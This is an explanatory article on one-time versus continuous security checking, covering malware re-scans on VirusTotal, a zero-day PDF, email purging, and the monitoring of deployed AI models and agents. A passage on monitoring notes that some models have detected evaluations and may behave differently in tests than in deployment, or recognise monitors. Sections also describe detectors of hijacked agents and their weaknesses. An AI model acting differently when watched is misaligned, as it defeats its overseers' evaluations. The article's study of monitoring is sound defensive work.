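# Point-in-time and continuous checking in AI safety monitoring

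## Why a passed check goes out of date

People who keep computer systems safe can check a file, an email or an AI model once, when it arrives or before its release, and rely on the result from then on. Or they can keep checking it, with newer tools or by watching what it does in use. Antivirus companies and mail providers have long done both. Companies that release AI models, websites where people share models and add-on skills for AI agents, and auditors of models already in use now face the same choice. An AI agent is a program in which a model acts by calling tools such as a mail client or a browser.

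A file can pass a check and later be found malicious without having changed. On 23 March 2026 a PDF appeared on VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files past several dozen antivirus engines. Opening the PDF in Adobe Reader started a hidden script that collected details of the computer and sent them to an attacker's server. When EXPMON (2026), the exploit-detection project of the researcher Haifei Li, published an analysis on 7 April, 5 of 64 engines flagged the file. Two days later Paganini (2026) reported in *Malicious PDF reveals active Adobe Reader zero-day in the wild* that 13 engines flagged the same, unchanged file. A variant had been on VirusTotal, also unchanged, since 28 November 2025, but a researcher identified it only on 8 April, 131 days later.

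A detector is any rule, program, model or test that classifies an item as harmful or harmless. A verdict is the detector's classification of one item on a particular date. A point-in-time check happens once, at upload, delivery or release, and people then rely on its result. A re-scan runs a newer or different detector on a previously checked item. Continuous monitoring means watching what an item or model does while it is in use.

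A point-in-time check tests an item for problems that are recognisable at the time and should keep it out. A re-scan tests whether the item would still be admitted now. Monitoring tracks what the item is doing, regardless of how it looked when it was admitted.

"Continuous" monitoring doesn't have to be constant. The glossary entry for *continuous monitoring* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as "maintaining ongoing awareness to support organizational risk decisions", and NIST (2011) explains that checks need only be frequent enough for those decisions, so a daily check can qualify. The term is used even more loosely for AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts any measurement of a system in at least partial working use, including repeated tests as well as observation.

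A gate is a point-in-time check that can refuse entry. It can stop harm before it starts, it gives a clear decision, and refusing an item at that stage causes little disruption because nobody depends on it yet. Items that pass may still need checking again, because some harm was unrecognisable at the gate or not yet present. Microsoft gives both reasons for re-checking delivered email: some malware could not be detected in transit, and attackers weaponise some content after delivery.

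### The detector improves

The PDF shows the simplest way for a verdict to expire, in which the item stays the same while knowledge of it grows. The delay can be longer. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that somebody uploaded a file to VirusTotal in August 2020, already suspecting it, and that Microsoft and the security firm FireEye identified it as a backdoor (a hidden way into a computer) the following March. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) allowed three to four years before relying on VirusTotal's labels, because the service can take months or years to flag a malicious file.

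Malware can also pass a scan without being disguised. dmpdump's *Low Detection Linux and macOS Backdoor* describes a program that had been on VirusTotal since 27 January 2026 and still had no detections in early March, although its developers had not tried to disguise the code. The article cautions that VirusTotal's engines lack some capabilities of the full antivirus products, so the lack of detections there does not prove that every installed product would have missed the file.

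Only a re-scan reliably detects this kind of expiry. The original check's result is not updated. Monitoring may catch the item if it does something recognisable, but it can't detect a dormant file until the file acts, and by then the harm may already have begun. To make re-scans possible, whoever runs the gate has to keep the item or at least its hash, a short code that in practice identifies one exact string of bytes.

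The verdict on an unchanged file can also change because scanners revise their answers and the platform adds and removes scanners, as *Maat* (2020), a study of VirusTotal's labels for Android apps, points out. The verdict also depends on the rule for combining the answers. Some researchers call an app malicious if one scanner flags it, others only if half do. The PDF was malicious on 7 April under the one-scanner rule but still harmless on 9 April under the half rule, because only 13 of 64 scanners had flagged it. Repeated scans therefore need a fixed decision rule, or nobody can tell a new finding from a change in the set of scanners.

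### The item changes

When an author publishes an update, the earlier check applies only to the old version, which nobody is running any more. This is the easy case, because a fingerprint reveals the change and the operator can check the new version.

Content that an item fetches from elsewhere is harder to check, because it can change while the item's fingerprint stays the same. The PDF could request more code from the attacker's server and run whatever came back. Li confirmed this by pointing the script at a private server and returning one harmless line, which Adobe Reader executed. The attacker's own server accepted Li's connection but sent nothing, perhaps because the test machine did not meet the attacker's conditions. A re-scan of the stored PDF can recognise the fetching mechanism, but the code that a particular victim would receive is not in the file, and monitoring can detect it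 only when it arrives. Li advised defenders to look for web traffic with an unusual label, "Adobe Synchronizer", since blocking the one known server would not stop variants that used another, as the November file did.

A customer never holds a copy of an AI model that runs on its maker's servers. The service's behaviour can change while its name and the model behind it stay the same (version drift), or the provider can replace, redirect or retire that model (product drift). The customer has no fingerprint to compare, so they must either repeat behavioural tests or monitor the model in use.

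### The use changes

A passed check can go out of date even when neither the detector nor the item changes, because people start using the item in a way the test didn't cover. This happened when developers gave language models tools. For example, a chat model might pass a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, and then someone connects it to a payment system, though the test didn't cover how it handles payments.

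*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared five models' behavior in chat and with tools, using 2,304 prompts. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its tool calls, and in some cases the gap between the two reached 66% of the requests refused in chat. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) isolates the cause more tightly by keeping prompts, policies and sampling settings fixed in a simulated financial setting. Adding executable tools still changed the models' safety. The paper also separates what a model says, what it attempts and what takes effect. Outside guardrails can block the effect while the attempts continue, so a monitor that records only completed harm would miss those attempts.

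Rerunning last year's chat test, even with a better grader, will not detect any of this. Detecting it requires a new test for the new use, or monitoring that records tool calls. Someone also has to compare present use with what the original check covered, which is dull work and easily neglected.

The monitor can go out of date for the same reason. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that search the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken over the agent. They hid the names of familiar tools to imitate a workplace where the tools are new. For a detector that reads the calls as a sequence, false alarms rose from 4.5% of harmless sessions to 73.7%. It had lost its lead over simpler detectors by the time about half the tools were unfamiliar. Hiding some tool names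 at random during training kept false alarms between 5% and 7%, so developers can fix this weakness if they anticipate it.

### Artefacts and behaviour

An artefact here is a fixed string of bytes, such as a file, a message or a set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who has a copy can confirm that it hasn't changed since last year and run a new detector on it, and the result for one copy applies to every copy. Behaviour is what happens when the artefact runs, which depends on the input, the surrounding software and, for most language models, chance.

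Even an ordinary document can behave differently in different programs. An exploit written for Microsoft Word may do nothing in LibreOffice, so EXPMON opens each file in specific versions of specific programs. In January 2026 Li retired the system's copies of Office 2010 and warned that it might now report an exploit for that version as "Undetected". A re-scan can therefore miss an exploit that the original check caught.

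The meaning of a pass depends on how the AI model was checked. A scan of a weights file can find malicious code packed in with the numbers, but it can't show whether the model will help someone write a phishing email. Finding that out requires running the model, and a single run shows little because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 uses, a test of 100 runs will miss it about nine times in ten, while a million uses in service will produce about a thousand instances.

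Rao and colleagues describe a difficulty that does not arise in quite the same way with files. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests and in deployment. Repeating the same test cannot settle whether they do. Monitoring real use helps, but a model that can recognise a test might also recognise a monitor.

An audit is a structured assessment of an AI model or its developer against stated criteria, and may examine artefacts, behaviour or both. It remains a point-in-time check unless an event such as a model update or an incident triggers a new audit. The practitioners Rao and colleagues consulted were still asking what separates an audit from monitoring.

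### False alarms when harm is rare

A detector might check 10,000 files, of which 100 are harmful, and catch 90% of the harmful files while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would miss 10 harmful files (false negatives) and flag 99 harmless ones (false positives). Only 90 of its 189 alerts, a little under half, would be right, even though the detector sounds very good.

The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends partly on the base rate, the share of items that are harmful to begin with. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer network with a million log entries a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless entries, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2%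 would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to look at them.

If p is the base rate, meaning the share of items that are harmful, a flag is right at least half the time only when the detector is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to flag a harmful item as a harmless one. At a base rate of 1% the required ratio is 99, and at 2% it is 49. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, derives this condition for tools that predict violent re-arrest before trial, but the same algebra applies to any detector. Rescaling the detector's scores does not help, because it leaves the items in the same order.

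One of the agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues built flags 77.1% of hijacked sessions and 19.2% of the others, a ratio of about 4. The table shows how its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, falls as attacks become rarer. Abbasi and colleagues report the precision for attack rates of 2% and 0.1%; the other rows are calculated from the two flagging rates above.

| Sessions with a successful attack | Alerts that are right | False alerts for each true one |
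|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 2% | 7.6% | 12.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 249 |

In the published evaluations covered by the audit, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. These rates fall at the end of the table where results look best.

Harmful files are rarer in a re-scan than at the gate, because the gate has already removed most of them. In the example of 10,000 files, suppose the gate removes everything it flags. That leaves 9,811 files, 10 of them harmful, for a base rate of about 0.1%. A better detector that finds all ten but still flags 1% of the harmless files also produces 98 false alarms, so only about one alert in eleven is right. A re-scan therefore needs either a much lower false positive rate than the gate or a quick way to review each alert before anyone deletes a file.

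### Lag and exposure

Detection lag is the time from an item's arrival to the first correct verdict on it. Removal lag is the time from that verdict until the item can do no more harm. Together they make up exposure, the total time a harmful item is available.

The March PDF shows why it helps to separate detection lag from removal lag. The file reached VirusTotal on 23 March. EXPMON's automatic system flagged it on the 26th, with a note that the feature was experimental and might well produce false positives. Li was busy with another project and did not examine the file until the week of 7 April. Adobe released a fix on 11 April. For a user who installed the fix at once, the detection lag was 3 days, the removal lag 16 and the total exposure 19. An instant detector would have shortened that exposure by at most 3 days. Twelve of the 19 days passed between the automatic flag and the published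 analysis.

The upload date only approximates when the file arrived. Help Net Security's *Acrobat Reader zero-day exploited in the wild for many months (CVE-2026-34621)* reports that attackers had used the flaw since November 2025 and possibly earlier. For the November variant, the same sum is 131 days plus 3 days, or 134 in total. If an engine flagged that file sooner and nobody noticed, some of the 131 days count as removal lag, but the total exposure is the same.

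## Scanning files once and again: the record from malware

The November PDF went unidentified for 131 days, but a single file can't show how common such delays are. Malware scanners keep dated results for hundreds of millions of files, and researchers have used these results to measure how often a first scan misses malware and how long the correction takes. They also found that a scanner's verdict on a file can change overnight and change back the next day, even though nobody has learned anything new about the file. Anyone who re-scans files will run into this problem.

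### From the first scan to a changed verdict

A scanning service first computes a file's hash and looks it up. If the service already has a verdict on that exact file, it can return that verdict without scanning the file again. This saves a lot of work, but it also means the service can keep returning old verdicts. According to *Analysis Rescans*, a help page from ReversingLabs, which sells malware scanning, a hash lookup returns the most recent stored result, and the customer has to request a new scan separately.

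If the hash is new, the service runs its antivirus engines, the parts of antivirus products that classify files. An engine may look for signatures (patterns taken from known malware), apply rules about suspicious features, or use a machine-learning model. The service stores each engine's result with the date of the scan, the engine's version and the date of its last update. Without the version and update date, nobody can tell later whether a changed result came from a better engine or from a fault.

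The service also has to decide what to keep. If it keeps the whole file, it can run any future detector on it. If it keeps only some features, such as the file's size, the outside functions it calls and the certificate that signed it, it can still search for files that resemble newly discovered malware. If it keeps only the hash, it can only check whether somebody has since identified that exact file as malware, and an attacker can defeat that check by changing one byte.

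After the engine makers issue updates, the service runs the engines again and compares the new results with the stored ones. Doing this for every file takes a lot of resources, so services choose which files to re-scan. ReversingLabs automatically re-scans files of special interest 24 hours after they first appear, and it re-scans a file that arrives from several sources each time it arrives. It also re-scans any file it is considering for its list of known harmless files, unless the file has had at least two scans in the past 14 days. This extra check makes sense because people tend to stop looking at a file once it is on such a list. These automatic re-scans use only the antivirus engines. The company's static analysis, which examines a file's contents without running it, starts again only when someone resubmits the file, so a customer who sees a recent scan date still needs to know which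 detector ran.

Finally, somebody has to act on a changed verdict by blocking the file, warning the people who have it, or releasing it if the service had blocked it by mistake. All of this requires a record of where the file went.

### Why VirusTotal's answers grow old

Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal, which checks it with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists of web addresses, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. VirusTotal installs new signatures as the antivirus companies distribute them. It sends the results to the submitter and to the companies, which use them to improve their own products. Users must combine the scanners' results into one verdict themselves.

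A stored report can go out of date even though the engines are kept current. *Maat* found that VirusTotal did not regularly re-scan the apps it held and left this to its users. VirusTotal's current documentation is consistent with that finding. *Request a file rescan (re-analyze)* explains how to order a new scan by sending a file's hash, and asks anyone planning more than 50,000 re-scans a day to get in touch first, because heavy use could overload the scanners. Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, write that the platform "regularly reanalyses files". That is true of files that users keep asking about, but it would be unwise to assume it of any particular file.

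Volume is probably the main reason. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the collection holds more than 2.4 billion files. In late 2021 the service produced about 1.7 million reports a day. Scanning every stored file once a month would take about 80 million scans a day, nearly 50 times as many.

A scan report can look current but be years old. *Maat* describes an Android app that other researchers had published as an example of a harmless one. No antivirus engine had flagged it, but the scan report dated from 2013. In a new scan in 2018, 17 engines flagged the app as malicious. It was a version of a known adware program, which shows unwanted advertisements.

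### A year of daily scans

For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) avoided old reports by requesting a new scan of every file every day. They took 14,423 Windows programs and program libraries that people had first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day, and the rest by none. They recorded the results from 65 engines until the end of September 2019, missing 18 of the 396 days because of power cuts and other technical failures. They did not know which files were malicious, so this part of the study measures how steady the engines' results were, not how accurate they were.

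The study counted a flip whenever an engine's result for a file differed from its result the day before. It found 2.57 million flips, and 68% of them came in pairs, with an engine changing its result and then changing it back the next day.

Still, fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 342 million daily answers the study collected differed from the day before. The flips add up because many engines scan each file over many days. A file that 65 engines scan daily for a year receives more than 20,000 answers, and the files with any flips had 196 each on average.

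Only 1,352 files, or 9%, had no flips during the year, and every engine called those files harmless throughout. Every file that an engine flagged at any point therefore had at least one flip. Of the files that no engine flagged on the first day, only 19% stayed free of flags for the whole study.

Most of those later flags were isolated, however. The published totals imply that at most 442 of the 7,226 files that started clean, about 6%, were ever flagged by two engines on the same day. Anyone who counted a single flag as a detection would have reported malware in four fifths of the clean files.

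The researchers used each engine's version number and update date to work out why the results changed. In 67% of flips, the engine had received an update between the two scans. Most of these updates did not change the version number, so an operator who stores only that number would miss them. Another 15% of flips came from engines whose version and update date were the same at both scans, and Zhu and colleagues had no good explanation for those. Version data were missing for a further 15%.

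The remaining 3% arose because VirusTotal runs several copies of each engine and doesn't always update them together. On day 175, this made the engine from the security company CrowdStrike change its answer on 3,739 files, more than a quarter of the total, and change it back a day later. For most of those files, the copy used on day 175 had an update from 2019, while the copies used on the days before and after had last received one in 2018. The newer copy wasn't necessarily right, but an operator who discards every one-day change as noise would miss that it gave a different answer.

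Waiting for all 65 engines to settle does not work. Only 9.4% of files kept the same results from the first day to the end, and after 50 days the share whose results would not change again was still 9.4%. The share of files stable from the first day rose to 43% without the 15 least stable engines, and to 88% with only the five most stable. With those five, 95% of files had settled by day 77.

The steadiest engines are not necessarily the most trustworthy. One of the five, Avast-Mobile, was steady because it labelled every file harmless. An engine whose labels never change may have stopped improving, or may not be suited to the files at all.

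### Why a count of engines is steadier

Most researchers who use VirusTotal set a threshold and call a file malicious if at least that many engines flag it. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers published from 2008 to 2018. Of the 93 that explained how they turned VirusTotal's results into labels, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those set it at one engine. Of all 115 papers, 104 relied on a single snapshot of the results.

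The table shows what happened to the 14,423 files over the year under three thresholds.

| Engines needed to call a file malicious | Files always harmless | Files always malicious | Files whose verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 48% | 49% | 3% |
| 40 | 53% | 16% | 30% |

Requiring two engines rather than one to flag a file removed nearly all the instability, and almost every file that had always counted as malicious still did. Most of the files whose labels had gone back and forth were now consistently labelled harmless, because only one engine at a time had flagged them, and most of those flags were probably errors. However, a two-engine rule also misses any malware that only one engine can recognise.

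A threshold makes the verdict more stable because changes in individual engines' results matter only when they move the total across the threshold. If 30 engines flag a file today and 27 flag it tomorrow, the verdict is the same under any threshold up to 27. Harmless files mostly get no flags or one, so with a threshold of one, a single mistake can change the verdict. A threshold around 40 or 50 is no more stable, because many malicious files have totals in that range. At a threshold of 50, the verdict changed for 45% of files, compared with fewer than 10% at any threshold from 2 to 31.

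False alarms fall quickly as more engines are required to flag a file. If each of 65 engines has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a given harmless file on a given day, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one engine flags it is 28%. The chance that at least two do is 4%, and the chance that at least three do is about 0.4%.

Real engines are not independent, so the true improvement is smaller. Antivirus companies license each other's engines, buy each other and share data. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines with nearly identical results and recommend giving such engines less weight. One group included GData, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan, so flags from all five may amount to only one independent result. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) required flags from five engines with no known relationship for *EMBER2024*, a collection of 3.2 million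 labelled files for training and testing malware detectors.

A verdict that stays the same over time can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested accuracy on files they knew to be malicious or harmless: 120 disguised copies of ransomware, 80 harmless programs disguised with the same tools, and 156 ordinary harmless programs. A threshold between 2 and 15 engines worked well when the harmless files were ordinary ones. No threshold worked well when they were disguised, because many engines flagged them too. Such files are not unusual, since software companies often disguise their code to stop competitors from copying it. The well-known engines that researchers tend to trust were not always better, and Symantec's raised many false alarms on disguised files.

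The researchers used the same files to compare VirusTotal's engines with the products people install. All 36 products disagreed with their VirusTotal versions on some of the malware. The VirusTotal version detected more of the malware for 25 products, but the installed version's alarms were more often correct for 26. These results temper dmpdump's caution about misses on VirusTotal, although the malicious files all came from four ransomware programs, a narrow basis for a general rule.

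These figures describe how engines labeled Windows programs in 2018 and 2019. When Zhu and colleagues followed 2,071 Android apps for 46 days that winter, 60% had no flips, and Microsoft's engine produced 41% of the flips in the rest. On the Windows files, AegisLab's engine had produced the largest share, 14%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the question again on a far larger scale in *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples*. An operator who wants to know how noisy a particular set of engines is today can measure this by scanning a few thousand files daily. The general lesson about thresholds will probably outlast the numbers, since it depends more on arithmetic than on any vendor's product.

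### Malware that passes its first scan

van Liebergen and colleagues looked for real late detections in a year of VirusTotal reports, from December 2020 to December 2021. The reports covered 235 million files, of which 209.6 million were new to the service. The researchers searched for new files that no engine had flagged at the first scan and that at least four engines flagged in the latest report. They left out 37,000 files whose verdict had changed within five minutes. That left about 600,000, or 0.3% of the new files.

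Half of the 600,000 changed within 7 days, and 12% within one day. The mean was 24 days, because some took far longer. PDFs made up 11% of the 600,000 but only about 5% of all the files, so the Adobe Reader case involved a type of file that is unusually hard for engines. Malicious PDFs typically carry an exploit, and attackers often send them to chosen victims, so engine makers have fewer copies to learn from.

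The true number is probably higher. The researchers had only one report for 82% of the files, so they could not detect a wrong first verdict on those. Verdicts on files that arrived near the end of the year had little time to change. The four-engine rule left out malware that only two or three engines recognised, and files that no engine ever flagged counted as harmless.

The 7-day figure should be read with care for the same reason. It measures the time until somebody requested a scan that produced four flags. An engine may have been able to recognise a file on the second day, even if nobody requested a scan until the seventh. The 0.3% is a share of all new files in the study, including those that engines flagged at once, so it isn't the chance that a clean result is wrong.

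Detection lags measured from the VirusTotal upload also leave out any time the file had already spent on victims' machines. van Liebergen and colleagues compared VirusTotal's dates with records from tens of millions of computers that ran one security company's software. For 2.1 million malicious files that appeared in both, VirusTotal received the file a median of 4.4 hours after it appeared on a customer's machine, and for 12% the delay was at least three months. Lags measured from the upload are therefore usually about right but occasionally far too short.

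The study also found a way to catch files that the engines were still missing. The researchers grouped files by VirusTotal's structural hash, a code that depends on features such as a file's size, its sections and the functions it imports. Changing one byte of a program gives it a new ordinary hash but often leaves the structural hash unchanged, so variants of the same program tend to share a group. In 29,000 groups, several engines had flagged most of the files, but those groups also contained 190,000 files that no engine had flagged.

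Nobody individually confirmed that the 190,000 were malicious. On collections of known malware, though, groups built from well-chosen features were 90% to 99% pure, meaning that nearly all members of a group belonged to the same malware family. The researchers grouped all 235 million files in 15 hours, using only the reports and never downloading the files. An operator who can't store every file can therefore still do a great deal of re-checking by storing each file's features.

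Joyce and colleagues built the delay into their method. From September 2023 to December 2024, they collected VirusTotal's results on new files within 24 hours of submission and looked each file up again at least 90 days later. A file could count as harmless only if it had been scanned at least 30 days after its first submission, and the researchers requested that scan themselves if nobody else had. They labeled a file harmless only if no engine flagged it in that scan, and malicious only if five unrelated engines flagged it, and they discarded the rest. This is a good way to get clean training data, but a mail provider or download site has to decide what to do with the doubtful files too.

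The procedure also produced a set of 6,315 malicious files that no engine had flagged at first. Some may have been designed to pass, since malware authors submit drafts to VirusTotal and revise them until no engine flags them. Joyce and colleagues tested whether a machine-learning detector would do better on these files than the engines had. Their measure combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are right, over all possible cutoffs, and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector scored 0.997 on ordinary test files, but 0.57 on the initially undetected malware mixed with harmless files from the same test.

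The base-rate effect explains part of that drop. Half of the ordinary test files were malicious, against about 2% in the harder test. But a third test used malware from families absent from the detector's training data, and the detector still scored 0.90 even though under 1% of the files were malicious. The files that the engines missed must therefore be hard to detect regardless of the base rate.

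A second general-purpose detector run on the first day may well miss the same evasive files as the first. The engines did detect those files after their makers issued updates over the following weeks, so re-scanning later with updated engines seems to help in a way that adding another detector to the first scan does not.

### How long to wait and which changes to believe

Haq and colleagues followed 1,500 recent malware samples for 90 days. On average, about 64% of the engines flagged each file on the first day, rising to almost 69% over the first 30 days and then staying flat. Other people had already identified these files as malware, so the study measures how recognition spreads between engines and provides little information about malware that everyone has missed. The researchers describe retrieving each file's report daily. If nobody had requested new scans of some files, the researchers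 would have been retrieving old reports, which would explain part of the flat stretch.

This is consistent with the year of daily scans, in which individual engines kept changing their verdicts. The total number of flags levels off after a month or so because later changes go in both directions and largely cancel out. Zhu and colleagues concluded that watching the same files for months brings little benefit. That is right for cleaning up noise, but late discoveries still happen, as the November PDF shows.

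No gate can hold every file for a month, so operators have to admit files on the first day's verdict and correct it afterwards. The evidence favours putting most of the early effort into the first month:

- Scans on the next two days expose the one-day blips, which three consecutive results are enough to identify.
- A scan after a week catches about half of the late detections that the 2021 data could reveal.
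- A scan after a month comes when recognition has mostly finished spreading between engines.
- A verdict that people will rely on for a long time, such as a place on a list of harmless files or a label in training data, deserves another scan at 90 days or later.

Ninety days is still short compared with the three to four years that *Marked for Disruption* allowed. The longer wait suits a historical study because nobody is at risk in the meantime.

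A changed verdict is believable when it lasts for three days, several unrelated engines share it, and the stored update dates show that those engines have changed since the last scan. An operator can safely automate the response to a change that passes all of these tests. A real discovery may fail them at first, because one engine has to recognise new malware before the others do, and for a while its flag looks just like an error. EXPMON's automatic flag on the March PDF was of this kind, and it was correct. A lone flag from a newly updated engine is a good reason to have a person look at the file, but not to delete it.

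Another reason not to delete is that verdicts can also revert. The Android app that went from no flags in 2013 to 17 in 2018 had only 10 when the *Maat* researchers scanned it again in April 2019. Under a threshold of 15 engines, the app would have counted as harmless, then malicious, then harmless again, though it was adware all along. A disguised but legitimate program could go through the same sequence, and in that case the malicious verdict would be the mistake.

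An operator who deletes a file because of a false alarm can't undo the mistake. It is safer to quarantine a suspect file, which keeps it intact but stops anyone from opening it. Each new verdict should be added to the file's history without overwriting the old ones. If the alarm turns out to be false, the owner has only lost access to the file for some days. A file released from quarantine should go back into the queue for re-scanning, because the engines that cleared it may flag it again.

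## Checking messages at delivery, on opening and after delivery

A re-scan that finds malware weeks late can still help, because many files stay on disks for years. Email attacks leave less time. A phishing message, which lures the reader to a fake website that collects passwords or card numbers, often does its harm within a day. Mail systems therefore check a message when it arrives, when the recipient opens a link or attachment, and afterwards, while it sits in the mailbox.

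### The check at delivery

The receiving server can examine a message's sender, text, links and attachments before anyone sees it, then reject the message, quarantine it or put it in the junk folder. In Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026), a test of add-on filters for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's basic filter let through 4 of 9,725 phishing messages (about 0.04%) and 21 of 1,013 malware samples (about 2%). The testers warn against generalising from these results, which reflect one configuration and one mix of mail. They also counted a message as stopped if at least one of their test installations quarantined it.

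*Seeing the Full Picture*, by Microsoft's competitor Proofpoint, reports a much worse figure. Across 696 trials on live company mail, 27.1% of the threats that Proofpoint's filter blocked at the median customer had got past Microsoft. Proofpoint sells that filter and ran the trials itself. Part of the gap may also come from the mail tested, since companies receive attacks written specially for them as well as the mass mailings that public spam feeds collect. A filter's miss rate therefore means little without a description of the mail used to test it.

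Even a very good filter can't recognise an attack that nobody has seen before. An attacker can also make a message harmful after it has passed:

1. The attacker sends a link to a harmless page, or to a redirect, an address that forwards visitors to another one.
2. The filter follows the link, finds nothing wrong and delivers the message.
3. The attacker puts a fake login page at the address, or points the redirect at one.

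A message's hash stays the same when the addresses behind its links change. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign against Instagram users that changed the addresses behind its redirects nine times in 24 hours. Phishing emails normally use redirects. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) matched about 21,000 reported emails to phishing sites and found that only 4% of the emails contained the address of the final phishing page.

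Other pages are harmful from the start, but their operators hide this by cloaking, which means showing a harmless page or an error message to any visitor that looks like a security scanner. A filter may then pass a link that is already dangerous. Senders can also learn by trial and error what a filter lets through.

### The check on opening

A check made when a user clicks a link can use everything defenders have learned since the message was delivered. All major web browsers make this check by default. When a user visits an address, the browser looks it up in a blocklist of known harmful addresses or runs it through a classifier, and shows a warning instead of the page if the address is flagged as harmful. Chrome, Safari and Firefox use Google's Safe Browsing blocklist. A mail service can also check links when they are clicked, by rewriting them so that each click goes through its own server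 first. Antivirus software on the recipient's computer can scan an attachment when the recipient opens it.

This kind of check works however old the message is and doesn't require searching millions of mailboxes. It also happens at the last moment when a warning can still prevent the harm.

Oest and colleagues estimated how much the browser warnings help by comparing victims whose browsers had built-in warnings to victims across all browsers. One hour after a phishing site was detected, attacks were 72% as effective as they had been just before detection. After two hours the figure was 44%, and from the seventh hour it stayed below 10%. The warnings take several hours to reach full effect, partly because the blocklist's operator has to confirm that the site is harmful and partly because some browsers are still using an older copy of the list.

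Evasion lengthens the delay. For *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) launched 2,862 harmless imitations of phishing sites and reported them to the main blocklists. The blocklists took as little as 55 minutes on average to block simple imitations, but up to 2 hours and 58 minutes when the sites used common tricks such as shortened links. Some imitations that showed the phishing page only after the visitor did something escaped the blocklists entirely. Browsers on phones also blocked fewer of the sites than their desktop versions, a serious gap because phones and tablets accounted for about 63% of the victims' traffic in *Sunrise to Sunset*. Both studies are several years old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

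### Zero-hour auto purge

Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge removes messages that its filter has already delivered. It re-scans mail when the detector changes. Microsoft updates its spam and malware signatures throughout the day, and the purge monitors those updates. It then searches only mail delivered in the last 48 hours for messages that now count as harmful. The new verdict determines how it handles each message.

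| New verdict | Messages affected | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Read and unread | Quarantine |
| Phishing, high confidence | Read and unread | Quarantine |
| Phishing, lower confidence | Read and unread | Junk folder or quarantine, as the organisation's policy sets |
| Spam | Unread only | Junk folder or quarantine, as the organisation's policy sets |

Microsoft does not explain why it treats spam differently, but the likely reason is that malware and phishing messages can still do harm after they are read. The recipient may not have opened the attachment yet, or may return to the link later. Spam mostly wastes the reader's attention, and moving it after it has been read can't undo that. Moving a message that someone has read and chosen to keep is also more likely to annoy them, particularly if the new verdict is wrong.

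The purge has gaps that an administrator could easily overlook. Some organisations set their policy to deliver suspected spam or phishing with a warning in the subject line. The purge leaves those messages in place unless they are high-confidence phishing, which it still quarantines. Lists of trusted senders and an organisation's own mail rules can also override the purge. If an administrator reports a false positive to Microsoft, the resulting exception lasts by default until 45 days after its last use, and it can block the purge even for malware. The purge doesn't cover mailboxes on an organisation's own servers.

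The purge moves messages without notifying users. This is convenient when the verdict is right, but after a wrong verdict, a legitimate message that someone saw in the morning may be in the junk folder by the afternoon, and they may not think to look there. Administrators' reports show which messages the purge has moved, so someone should read those reports regularly.

Until recently the purge also skipped messages in the Deleted Items folder. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that it would extend the search to that folder, starting in June and finishing by late July. Deleted messages can still do harm because users can open them from the folder. Some messages also end up there without anyone meaning to delete them. Outlook moves a calendar invitation there once the user accepts it, and messages that users report as phishing can end up there too, so under the old rule the purge could miss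 a message because a user had reported it.

The 48-hour limit suits phishing better than malware. Half of the late detections in the 2021 VirusTotal data, which covered files from many sources besides email, took more than a week. If someone had emailed the Adobe Reader PDF on the day it reached VirusTotal, the purge would have stopped searching for it a day before EXPMON's automatic system flagged it. An organisation therefore needs another way to re-scan old attachments.

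Chat messages are easier to withdraw than emails because everyone in a Microsoft Teams chat sees the same copy, while each recipient of an email has their own. Blocking a Teams message therefore removes it for the whole group. The purge also covers Teams messages for up to 48 hours, if the organisation has the right licence.

### What Microsoft's 96% measures

Microsoft publishes its own measurements of how much the purge contributes in organisations that use another company's filter on top of Microsoft's. *Clarity in complexity*, from December 2025, credited the purge with 45% of the malicious mail removed after delivery. *From transparency to action* gave a figure of 70.8% for November 2025 to January 2026, and Microsoft reported 96.03% for February to April 2026.

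The percentage is Microsoft's share of the malicious messages that reached an inbox and that either Microsoft or the added filter later removed. It excludes messages that both missed. The added filters' share was 55% in the first of these reports and 29.2% in the second, so their share and Microsoft's add up to 100% each time. Microsoft has also written that its product "removed 70.8% of malicious mail found in the inbox", which is easy to misread as a share of all malicious mail that got through.

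Suppose 1,000 malicious messages reach people's inboxes. If Microsoft later removes 96 of them and the added filter removes 4, Microsoft scores 96%, though 900 remain. It would also score 96% if it removed 960 and the filter removed 40, leaving none. The score can rise because the filter removes less than it used to, or because Microsoft removes messages that the filter would otherwise have removed. The increase from 45% to 96% may well reflect a better purge, but it doesn't show that fewer malicious messages stay in inboxes.

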